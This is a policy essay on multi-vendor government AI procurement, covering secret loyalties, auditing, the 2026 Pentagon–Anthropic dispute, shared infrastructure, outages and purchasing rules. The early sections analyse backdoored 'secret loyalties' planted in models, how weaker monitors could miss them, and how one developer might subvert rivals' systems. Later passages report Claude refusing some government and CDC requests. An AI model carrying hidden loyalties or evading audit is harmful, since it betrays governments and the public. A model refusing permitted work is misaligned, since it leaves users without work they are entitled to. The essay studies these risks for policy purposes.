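Davidson and colleagues argue for buying from several developers because they expect secret loyalties in AI models to become easier to create. A developer's chief executive now needs many engineers to train a model, and any of them might object or reveal the plan. Once AI systems do most AI research, the chief executive could have them insert the loyalty, and each generation of models could pass it on to the next.

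The next premise is that outsiders need AI of similar ability to find such a loyalty, because auditors with much weaker systems could miss it. If one project is far ahead of the others, it may become both the military's main supplier and the only organisation able to inspect what it supplies. That would make the project a single point of failure, because nobody else could catch its leaders if they abused their position.

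If several projects have similar abilities, each can examine the others' systems, and none has abilities the others cannot match, such as advanced hacking. Davidson and colleagues therefore want governments to buy from several providers and to avoid merging AI development into one project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. They think a serious risk of a coup remains even with several companies of similar ability.

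The premise that vendors have similar ability could fail when the safeguard is most needed. Davidson and colleagues themselves expect the number of leading projects to shrink, because training costs are rising, the first company to automate AI research could pull far ahead, and governments may merge projects for security. If AI research became ten times as fast, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace. Public comparisons might not reveal such a lead, since developers use new models internally for months before releasing them. A government could find three vendors' products equally good while one vendor had a much better unreleased model.

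How capable the monitor needs to be also depends on the task. A rival's system can catch a tampered recommendation on a benefits claim if it reads the payslip correctly, even if it is much less capable than the model it is checking. Judging whether a long military plan secretly favours somebody is much harder, and a weaker system might be no use. Inspecting the model itself may require access to its internal workings and training data, which companies are unlikely to show their competitors, so a government auditor would probably have to do it.

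Using several vendors also works as a safeguard only if the rivals do not work together. Commercial competition helps, since a company that exposed a rival's secret loyalty could win that rival's contracts. The same incentive could produce false alarms, so someone other than the accusing vendor has to investigate. With only three leading developers, however, an agreement between two chief executives would give them control of a majority.

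One developer could also subvert the others' systems without their agreement. A company with a large lead in hacking might break into them. A secret loyalty might even spread by accident if one developer trained its model on another's answers. Experiments have shown preferences passing between different models through ordinary prose, but nobody has shown this happening with a secret loyalty.

### Division and voting with a compromised developer

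Suppose three ministries buy AI from three developers, and each developer independently has a 5% chance of having built a secret loyalty into its model. Nobody knows the real probability, but the figure makes it possible to compare arrangements. If each ministry uses a different developer's model, the chance that at least one ministry has a disloyal system is

1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%.

If all three models vote on every decision, disloyal models control the result only when at least two are disloyal. The chance of that is 0.7%, using the earlier formula for voting errors, 3p² − 2p³.

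| Arrangement | At least one ministry captured | All three captured | If one vendor withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vendor for all three ministries | 5% | 5% | No ministry has a system |
| A different vendor for each ministry | 14.3% | 0.0125% | One ministry has no system |
| Three vendors vote in every ministry | 0.7% | 0.7% | Two systems remain in each |
| Two vendors cross-check in every ministry | 0.25% | 0.25% | One system remains in each |

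Dividing the three ministries among three developers makes it almost three times as likely that a disloyal developer controls at least one ministry, but 400 times less likely that disloyal developers control all three. For most public services that is probably a good trade, because the other two ministries would still work and could help repair the damage. It may be a bad trade for the armed forces. Davidson and colleagues note that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening. Dividing autonomous weapons among three suppliers would then give a plotter three chances to get enough weapons for a coup. This is presumably why they recommend that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI systems to stage one.

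The 0.7% figure for voting assumes that two disloyal systems push for the same outcome. If one serves its developer's chief executive and the other a foreign intelligence service, their votes may often cancel out. But even a single disloyal system has some power in a vote, because it decides every case on which the other two disagree. If the benefits office used three systems whose errors had a correlation of 0.5, a disloyal one could settle about 4,750 claims a year either way. In a cross-check, those claims would go to a caseworker instead.

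All these figures hold only if the developers are independent. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a single cause, such as a successful hack, corrupts all three models at once, while each model's total risk stays at 5%. The vote then fails about 1.5% of the time, twice as often as before. If the three ministries are instead divided among the models, the chance of losing all three rises to about 1%, 80 times as high as before. Shared cloud providers, investors or chips could be other common causes.

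### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic fought over how much control a vendor may keep. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* reported that Claude was the first model on the Pentagon's classified networks and that ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok were in use only in unclassified settings.

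Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for purposes such as offensive hacking and analysing foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. The district court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the military used the model.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two prohibitions, one concerning autonomous weapons and the other surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to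 put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

Relations worsened over the US raid that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. A senior official told Axios that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the raid, in a way that implied disapproval. Anthropic denied discussing particular operations. The official also conceded that the military would struggle to replace Claude quickly, because other developers were behind in specialised government applications.

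Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. According to the court's account, Hegseth praised Claude and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who "would never hold any veto power" over it. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise the Pentagon would label the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company endangers national security and the second that it is essential to it.

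Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. In early March Hegseth formally applied the label under two laws, and the Pentagon told its staff to remove Claude within 180 days. Negotiations continued, and on March 4, a day after the formal decision, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

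Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts on March 9. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26, but the Pentagon's chief technology officer said its ban still stood, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, declined on April 8 to suspend the designation under the other law. The court was reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

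Meanwhile the Pentagon signed deals with other leading AI developers, eight according to Defense One and seven according to some other accounts. Michael said the companies had promised to let the Pentagon use their tools for all lawful purposes. At a conference that spring, he said that the Pentagon had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and would "never again" be so. He also said it could not simply have turned on another model, because fitting one into classified systems takes a lot of work.

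On August 27 Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. Lin also found that the law behind the designation in that case applies to covert sabotage, not open disagreement about a contract. By then the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, and argued instead that the company might poison a future version. Lin answered that many software suppliers could do the same, and noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The district court's ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor.

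The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on September 25 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), where two of three judges upheld the designation under a 2018 supply-chain security law. They noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). They held that the President and the Secretary must decide how to balance the risks. They also worried that "overly constrained" models could shut down unexpectedly and make military operations fail, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026).

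The rulings concern different laws, so each side won something. The Pentagon could keep removing Claude and exclude it from defence work, according to the Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But Lin had blocked both the ban across the rest of the government and the order against doing any business with Anthropic. The government said it would appeal Lin's rulings.

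On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

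### Freedom from a vendor's veto

The dispute can be read as a success for using several vendors. Voters in a democracy elect the government, not its software suppliers, so a vendor should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor that becomes essential to the military and then reserves control over lawful uses. While Claude was the only model on the classified networks, Anthropic's refusal put existing work at risk. With eight suppliers, one refusal would be much less disruptive.

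It is less clear how much of a veto Anthropic had. It could not switch Claude off, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. The best evidence for a veto is Michael's account of a December 2025 meeting, at which Anthropic's leaders reportedly said that the Pentagon would have to call them to ask for an exception to one of their limits. A model that refuses tasks is also an obstacle, whatever the contract allows. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. A second vendor is a good remedy for this kind of refusal, since staff can give the task to another model the same day.

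The Pentagon was able to break with Anthropic before other models had replaced Claude on its classified systems partly because rivals wanted the work, but it also had the supply-chain laws, the Defense Production Act and an enormous budget. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures against it could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A city's benefits office in a dispute with its vendor would lack those legal powers and that budget, so it would depend much more on having a real alternative.

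The new arrangement does less to prevent hidden objectives. At a hearing in May, two appeals judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor could justify excluding it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The eight replacements are unpredictable too. If each had an independent 5% chance of containing a secret loyalty, the chance that at least one did would be 34%. Having eight suppliers reduces this danger only if their systems check one another.

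### The loss of a vendor's refusal

The same events can be read as the loss of a safeguard. A government's only vendor can stop a dangerous use, or at least delay it, by refusing. With eight vendors, all eight have to refuse, so the most permissive one in effect sets the limits for the whole government. If each vendor independently had an 80% chance of refusing some abusive but arguably lawful use, all eight would refuse it only 17% of the time.

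After a dispute like this one, the government's treatment of a vendor that refused will probably affect whether other vendors refuse. Trade associations told the district court that their members feared similar treatment. Anthropic likewise argues in its petition that the September ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A vendor is more likely to agree to the government's demands if it knows it can be replaced and has seen what happened to a company that refused.

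Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy from several developers, and that developers put rules against helping with coups into their models and their government contracts. These recommendations conflict if only some developers adopt the rules, because a head of state who is planning a coup can then give the important work to the others. Having several vendors protects the state against a disloyal developer, but it doesn't protect the public if every system obeys a disloyal leader. The two recommendations are compatible only if all vendors have to meet the same minimum rules.

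A company's refusal was never a very reliable safeguard. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out that companies are badly placed to police government use, partly because many contracts forbid them to keep any data. Officials and soldiers have often been a better check, since they can see what they are being asked to do. In South Korea in 2024, several military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, which probably prevented something worse. Replacing such people with AI systems would remove that check. A perfectly reliable system that obeyed a coup leader would be a catastrophe even if its developer had hidden nothing in it.

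Forethought therefore proposes rules that would bind the government directly. Legislatures would set limits on military and surveillance uses, agencies would keep full logs of what they asked AI to do, and auditors would have the right to examine them. Forethought also suggests training government AI systems to follow the law and not just instructions.

Suppose a minister tells the benefits office to search claimants' bank statements for donations to an opposition party. If one vendor's terms forbid this, the office can send the files to another vendor, and the first may never find out. A law against such searches would still apply after the switch, and an auditor could find the request in the log.

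## Whether many vendors are really independent suppliers

Competing AI vendors often rent computers from the same companies, use chips from the same factories and have the same investors. A government that replaces one vendor with several may therefore still depend on a single company that supplies them all. If a benefits office divides its claims among four vendors that all run their models in one data centre, a power cut there stops work on every claim, just as it would with one vendor.

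### Measuring concentration at each layer

Economists measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the vendors' percentage shares. A market with one vendor scores 100² = 10,000, and a market with four equal vendors scores 4 × 25² = 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal vendors that would produce it. If one vendor handled 70% of the office's claims and three others handled 10% each, the score would be 5,200, equivalent to about 1.9 equal vendors.

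Suppose four equal vendors rent their computers from two equal cloud companies. The model layer still scores 2,500, but the cloud layer scores 2 × 50² = 5,000, and a failure at either cloud company could halt half the office's work. If one manufacturer made all the chips, that layer would score 10,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market scoring above 1,800 is highly concentrated, so even four equal vendors are well above the threshold.

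Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found in 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each received 30% to 40% of British customers' spending on cloud services. Those two shares alone add between 1,800 and 3,200 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which measures market concentration by summing the squares of firms' market shares. The CMA also found that fewer than 1% of customers switched providers in a year.

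A high score does not always mean that one failure would be serious. If each of the four vendors could move its work from one cloud to the other within minutes, the cloud layer would still score 5,000, but neither cloud company alone could stop a vendor from operating. Moving the work would require each cloud to have enough spare computers for the other's customers, which is doubtful while developers are short of computing power.

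### Who supplies whom in late 2026

| Layer | Some of the main companies | How rival vendors overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI | Separate developers, though some have trained on others' outputs |
| Integrators | Palantir, Microsoft | Several products may run on the same model |
| Clouds and data centres | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, SpaceX | Anthropic rents from all four, and each of them also develops models |
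| Chips | Nvidia, AMD, Google with Broadcom | TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips for all of them |
| Investors | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia | Microsoft owns part of OpenAI and has agreed to buy shares in Anthropic |

SpaceXAI is the current name of xAI, the maker of Grok, which is now part of SpaceX.

Integrators build other companies' models into products for government but don't want to be held responsible for those models. In comments on a proposed purchasing rule, Palantir called it "fundamentally flawed and irrational" to hold a platform provider to standards for models it has no control over (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir has a point, since it cannot retrain another company's model. But an office that buys from two integrators may be relying on the same underlying model under both contracts, with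 no one accepting responsibility for that model's errors.

Anthropic's computing agreements show how interconnected the cloud layer has become. They include up to 5 gigawatts of capacity with Amazon, another 5 with Google and the chip designer Broadcom from 2027, and $30 billion of capacity on Microsoft's cloud, according to Invezz (2026). A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Anthropic also rented more than 300 megawatts at Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis.

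SpaceX, which owns Grok, also rents computing capacity to Anthropic, which makes Claude. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, but either side can end the arrangement on 90 days' notice, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026). Google has bought capacity from xAI too, as Willison noted in June. If SpaceX gave notice, Anthropic would probably have to ration Claude until it found other capacity. An agency that kept Grok and Claude as alternatives to each other would therefore rely on SpaceX for all of Grok and for part of the computing capacity behind Claude. The arrangement also gives SpaceX a reason not to harm Anthropic, which pays it $15 billion a year.

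### Cloud companies' stakes in the developers they host

Cloud companies also own stakes in the developers that rent from them. After Anthropic's stock market listing, Amazon would own 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7%, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Amazon also has notes that would raise its stake to 23.8% if converted into shares. A group of chip and cloud suppliers, including Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD and Google, agreed to buy another $26 billion of stock. Microsoft owns 27% of OpenAI and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26%, according to Pritchard's *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (2026).

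A company can own a large stake in an AI vendor without controlling it. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic generally carry no votes, and a company owned by Anthropic's founders would have 50.1% of the voting power, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). At OpenAI, the foundation appoints the board, although Microsoft has a slightly larger stake than the foundation.

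Shares without votes can still weaken competition, because Google gains a little whenever Anthropic wins a contract that Google loses. In 2000 the economists Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop proposed an adjusted concentration index for such cases. For a stake without control, the formula multiplies the two companies' market shares by the size of the stake and adds the result to the standard index. If Google and Anthropic were two of four equal vendors, Google's 13.7% stake would add 25 × 25 × 0.137, or about 86 points, to an index of 2,500. That increase is small, below the 100 points at which US regulators begin to presume that a merger in a highly concentrated market is harmful.

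It may matter more that some investors also supply the developers' cloud services. In January 2025 staff of the US Federal Trade Commission reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The developers had agreed to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. The cloud companies also gained some rights to be consulted and access to sensitive technical and business information. The staff warned that such partnerships could make it harder for the developers to change clouds and for other developers to get computing power, but did not conclude that anybody had broken the law.

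The CMA examined the same three partnerships under British merger law and took none of them further. It decided in 2024 that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic and that Amazon's partnership fell outside its jurisdiction. In 2025 it found that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not since gained control. Because these decisions were about whether the CMA could investigate the deals as mergers, they don't establish that the companies are independent enough for a government to use one as a backup for another.

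### The outages of September 3, 2026

On the morning of September 3, 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all failed within about an hour and a half. Anthropic recorded errors from about 13:23 UTC and xAI from 13:30, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex followed at about 14:43. In *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, Ticong (2026) calculated from the companies' incident records that all three services were affected at once for 93 minutes. Some users also reported trouble with Gemini, but Google had not acknowledged any failure.

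The companies gave different explanations. OpenAI blamed a routing error, which it fixed after about 34 minutes. It later recorded a second period of errors. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure issue, and SpaceXAI confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). SpaceXAI also apologised to its "impacted compute partners".

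Claude and Grok may well have failed for the same reason, since Anthropic rents computers in Memphis and the two failures began seven minutes apart. Neither company has confirmed this. OpenAI's failure could have been a coincidence or a consequence of the other two. ITPro reported that some users suggested ChatGPT was overloaded because so many people had switched to it. CircleID found no evidence of a shared cause for all three, and Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds reported no major failures at the time.

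Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three services to go down at once, and a rough calculation supports this. If each were unavailable 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year, and they failed independently, all three would be down together for about 32 seconds a year. But failures probably cluster at busy times. If they all fell in the busiest quarter of the week, the expected overlap would rise to about eight minutes a year. The actual overlap of 93 minutes was far longer than either figure. This is some evidence that the failures were connected, though a single event can't settle the matter.

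For the benefits office, such an outage would be a nuisance. It handles about 50 claims an hour during working hours, so fewer than 80 would have had to wait. The outage would have been much more serious for an emergency call centre that used Claude and kept Grok on standby. Some institutions did lose two services at once. Duke University's *AI* (2026), a status page, told staff at the North Carolina university that Claude was having problems after its IT office had already warned of an outage at OpenAI.

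A standby vendor should use different data centres from the main vendor and have enough spare capacity for a sudden rush of customers. Ticong also recommends temporarily removing the main model from a workflow to test whether employees can complete the same task with the backup.

### How a few vendors could act as one

Even if the vendors shared no data centres or investors, they might want the same things from government. Four companies with a common interest could lobby for the same law and offer the same terms. They could also become indispensable as a group, so that officials could dismiss any one of them but not all four.

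AI companies already lobby together. According to Will, more than 230 companies, including Palantir, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI, signed a letter in July 2026 urging the US government to protect open-weight models. The letter argued that such models help users avoid dependence on a single provider, which makes it a poor example for critics of the industry. But it shows that these companies can coordinate, and they could do so again for a cause that doesn't help their customers.

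Vendors might also keep their prices high without ever discussing them. In a standard economic model, n identical vendors share a government's business at a high price. Any of them could undercut the others and win all the work once, but prices would then collapse for good. A vendor that keeps to the high price earns 1/n of the profit in every round of contracts, while one that undercuts earns all of it in a single round. Keeping the price high pays if

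δ ≥ 1 − 1/n,

where δ is the value today of a dollar of profit in the next round. For four vendors, δ must be at least 0.75. At an interest rate of 10%, δ is 0.91 with yearly contracts, so as many as 11 vendors could keep the price high. With three-year contracts it falls to 0.751, which is only just enough for four. Larger and less frequent contracts therefore make undercutting more tempting, although they also tie the government to the winner for longer.

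Current prices do not fit this model, since Google has offered Gemini to federal agencies almost for free. But vendors often give discounts to win customers who will later find it hard to leave. If all vendors ended their discounts at about the same time, an agency would gain little from being able to switch.

A government might be able to replace one vendor but not several at once, because the remaining vendors could lack the capacity. If one of four equal vendors withdrew, the other three would each have to handle a third more work. If three insisted on the same condition, such as a ban on audits of their models, a government that refused would need the fourth to handle four times as much work, and that vendor could then ask for almost anything in return.

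### Rivalry, entry and antitrust law

The best reply to this argument is that vendors want each other's contracts. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's break with Anthropic, which a cartel member would be unlikely to do. Vendors' interests also conflict over regulation. Nvidia, which publishes open models, wants legal duties to fall on whoever handles the government's data, but Palantir handles such data and doesn't want duties that concern other companies' models.

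People other than vendors also influence the rules. GSA, the federal purchasing agency, removed or narrowed several requirements after companies criticised a draft of its AI clause, but civil-liberties groups had also opposed one of those requirements. GSA also adopted a definition of protected information much like one proposed by the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman, according to Will (2026) in *‘Hallelujah’*.

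New companies could break up an oligopoly, but building a frontier model is extremely expensive. Anthropic has raised $141 billion and has roughly $800 billion in computing commitments, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Entry is much easier for ordinary casework, because a small company can adapt an open-weight model to read payslips and run it on rented computers or the office's own. That works well for the benefits office but does little for an intelligence agency that needs the most capable model available.

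Antitrust law also covers only part of the problem. American law forbids competitors to agree on prices or divide up contracts, but courts generally do not treat similar prices as illegal without evidence of an agreement. Under the Supreme Court's Noerr-Pennington doctrine, companies may usually lobby the government together even if the law they want would reduce competition. Antitrust authorities could therefore punish a secret agreement between four vendors but could do little if the vendors reached the same position without an agreement.

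### Whether competition makes models differ

Competition might also lead developers to make their models less alike. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) studies this with a mathematical model in which people use AI tools to produce content and earn less when others produce the same thing.

In a simple example, two writers each ask the same tool for one of two kinds of article. Readers value the first kind at 3 and the second at 2, and if both writers choose the same kind, they split its value. Without competition, each would always write the first kind. With it, a writer does best by choosing the first kind with a probability p at which both kinds pay equally well:

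3(1 − p/2) = 2(1 − (1 − p)/2).

This gives p = 0.8, so each writer chooses the less popular kind a fifth of the time. Readers would be better off with p = 0.6. Their expected value is 3 if both writers always choose the more popular kind, 3.6 at p = 0.8 and 3.8 at p = 0.6.

Raghavan proves that the pattern holds more generally. More competitors, or a larger penalty for being similar, lead to more varied content, but never more varied than is best for society. A tool that does well on its own may also be worth little when many competitors use it. Raghavan tested the predictions by having language models play Scattergories, a word game in which an answer scores only if nobody else gives it. Which model was best depended on how strong the competition was.

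The result requires a penalty for similarity, which government casework normally lacks. Raghavan gives the example of teachers who use AI to write homework problems. They have no reason to avoid each other's problems until someone posts solutions online. Similarly, if an office judges bids only on accuracy and price, a vendor loses nothing when its system makes the same mistakes as a rival's. The office could create a penalty by counting the errors each bidder's system shares with the one the office already has. One office is too small a customer to change how developers train frontier models, but smaller vendors that adapt models for benefits work might respond.

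### What semiconductors suggest about second sources

Chip companies often met the US military's demand for a second source by licensing their designs to competitors. IBM also wanted a second supplier for the Intel processor in its personal computer, and in 1982 Intel agreed to share its designs with AMD.

The closest equivalent in AI is to buy one model through several clouds. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Claude, so an agency with accounts at two of them could keep using it if one cloud failed. As with a chip from a second plant, every copy would make the same mistakes. Unlike a chip buyer, who kept the chips already bought, the agency would lose the model if Anthropic withdrew it, because the clouds need Anthropic's permission to sell it.

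Second-sourcing began with identical copies, but after well over a decade it had also helped to create a competitor with its own designs. Intel declined to share its 386 processor, introduced in 1985, and became the only supplier. By then AMD had learned enough to make a compatible chip of its own, which it began to sell in 1991, and it later designed quite different processors. A government that paid small companies to host and adapt open-weight models might similarly get little diversity at first and more later.

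The Air Force's purchase of fighter engines is a better precedent for a government that now wants different designs. In 1984 it split an order between General Electric and Pratt & Whitney, which had each designed an engine that could power the F-16. A flaw in one design would not ground every aircraft, but the Air Force had to pay to develop two engines and had to maintain both.

### What purchasing rules require

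Two April 2025 memoranda from the US Office of Management and Budget set the general rules for how federal agencies use and buy AI. M-25-21 covers use. For uses with serious effects on people, including decisions about benefits, it requires testing beforehand, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. M-25-22 covers purchasing and addresses vendor lock-in, the difficulty of leaving a supplier. Agencies should seek contracts that let them move their data and models elsewhere, make pricing clear and oblige a departing vendor to pass on what its successor needs to know. An agency could comply with both while using one vendor for everything, as long as it could leave that vendor.

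GSA's AI clause adds detailed terms to individual contracts. It took effect on October 19, 2026, and applies when agencies buy products in which a language model is an important feature and handles government data (the law firm Wiley, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, 2026). The clause overrides conflicting terms of service, which gives the government some protection if several vendors adopt the same restrictive terms. The government may suspend use of a model at any time, and a contractor dismissed for cause can owe up to 25% of the order's value towards the cost of shutting the system down (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026).

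Earlier drafts dealt with switching more directly. The March draft aimed to prevent lock-in through rules on portability and system changes, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Another law firm, Alston & Bird, describes a proposed version that would have required 30 days' notice before a contractor added or replaced a model.

The final clause gives contractors seven days to report a change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes a model less accurate. The benefits office decides about 1,900 claims a week, so a fault could affect that many before the office learned of it. The duty also covers only changes for the worse. If an update made one vendor's model more accurate but also more like a rival's, the vendor would not have to report it under this provision, even though the two systems would be less useful as checks on each other.

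Parts of the American rules may reduce model diversity. The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), defined "American AI systems" by reference to M-25-22. Holland & Knight report that it would have banned foreign AI systems. The final clause exempts some software from its requirements on foreign control, including models whose training data and code are public. Models with only public weights are not exempt, which probably makes it hard for a contractor to build on Chinese models such as Qwen. There are security reasons for the rule, but it leaves agencies with fewer models to choose from, most of them made by a few American companies.

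A common standard for political neutrality could have a similar effect. An executive order of July 2025 requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles". GSA removed most references to those principles from its clause, but the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, told Will that an official could use the remaining language to pressure a vendor. If officials pressured every vendor in the same way, they could give all the models the same political bias.

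British rules likewise focus on keeping buyers free to leave a supplier. The government's 2020 guidelines for AI procurement advise departments to avoid lock-in. They also recommend diversity, but in the team making the purchase rather than in the models. The Procurement Act 2023 requires authorities to consider dividing a large contract into lots, but allows them to award every lot to the same supplier.

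The European Union offers buyers more tools. Its Data Act gives cloud customers the right to switch providers with at most two months' notice and bans switching charges from January 2027. Its 2014 procurement directive lets an authority limit how many lots one bidder can win. The benefits office could use such a limit to ensure that a different vendor handled each of its three kinds of claim, though all three vendors might use the same model. The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess eligibility for public benefits as high-risk. It mentions backup systems as one way to make such systems robust, but the backup could be an identical copy.

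None of the requirements described here obliges a public body to use models that fail on different cases. The closest rule is in the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which applies to banks and other financial companies. Before buying an important computing service, a company must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace, whether the company already depends on that supplier or a closely connected one, and what risks long chains of subcontractors pose. It may still go ahead with the purchase, and it doesn't have to compare the suppliers' errors. Public bodies could ask the same questions about the model, cloud and data centre behind each bid. GSA's clause already requires contractors to keep records on some of their subcontractors, which would help answer them.
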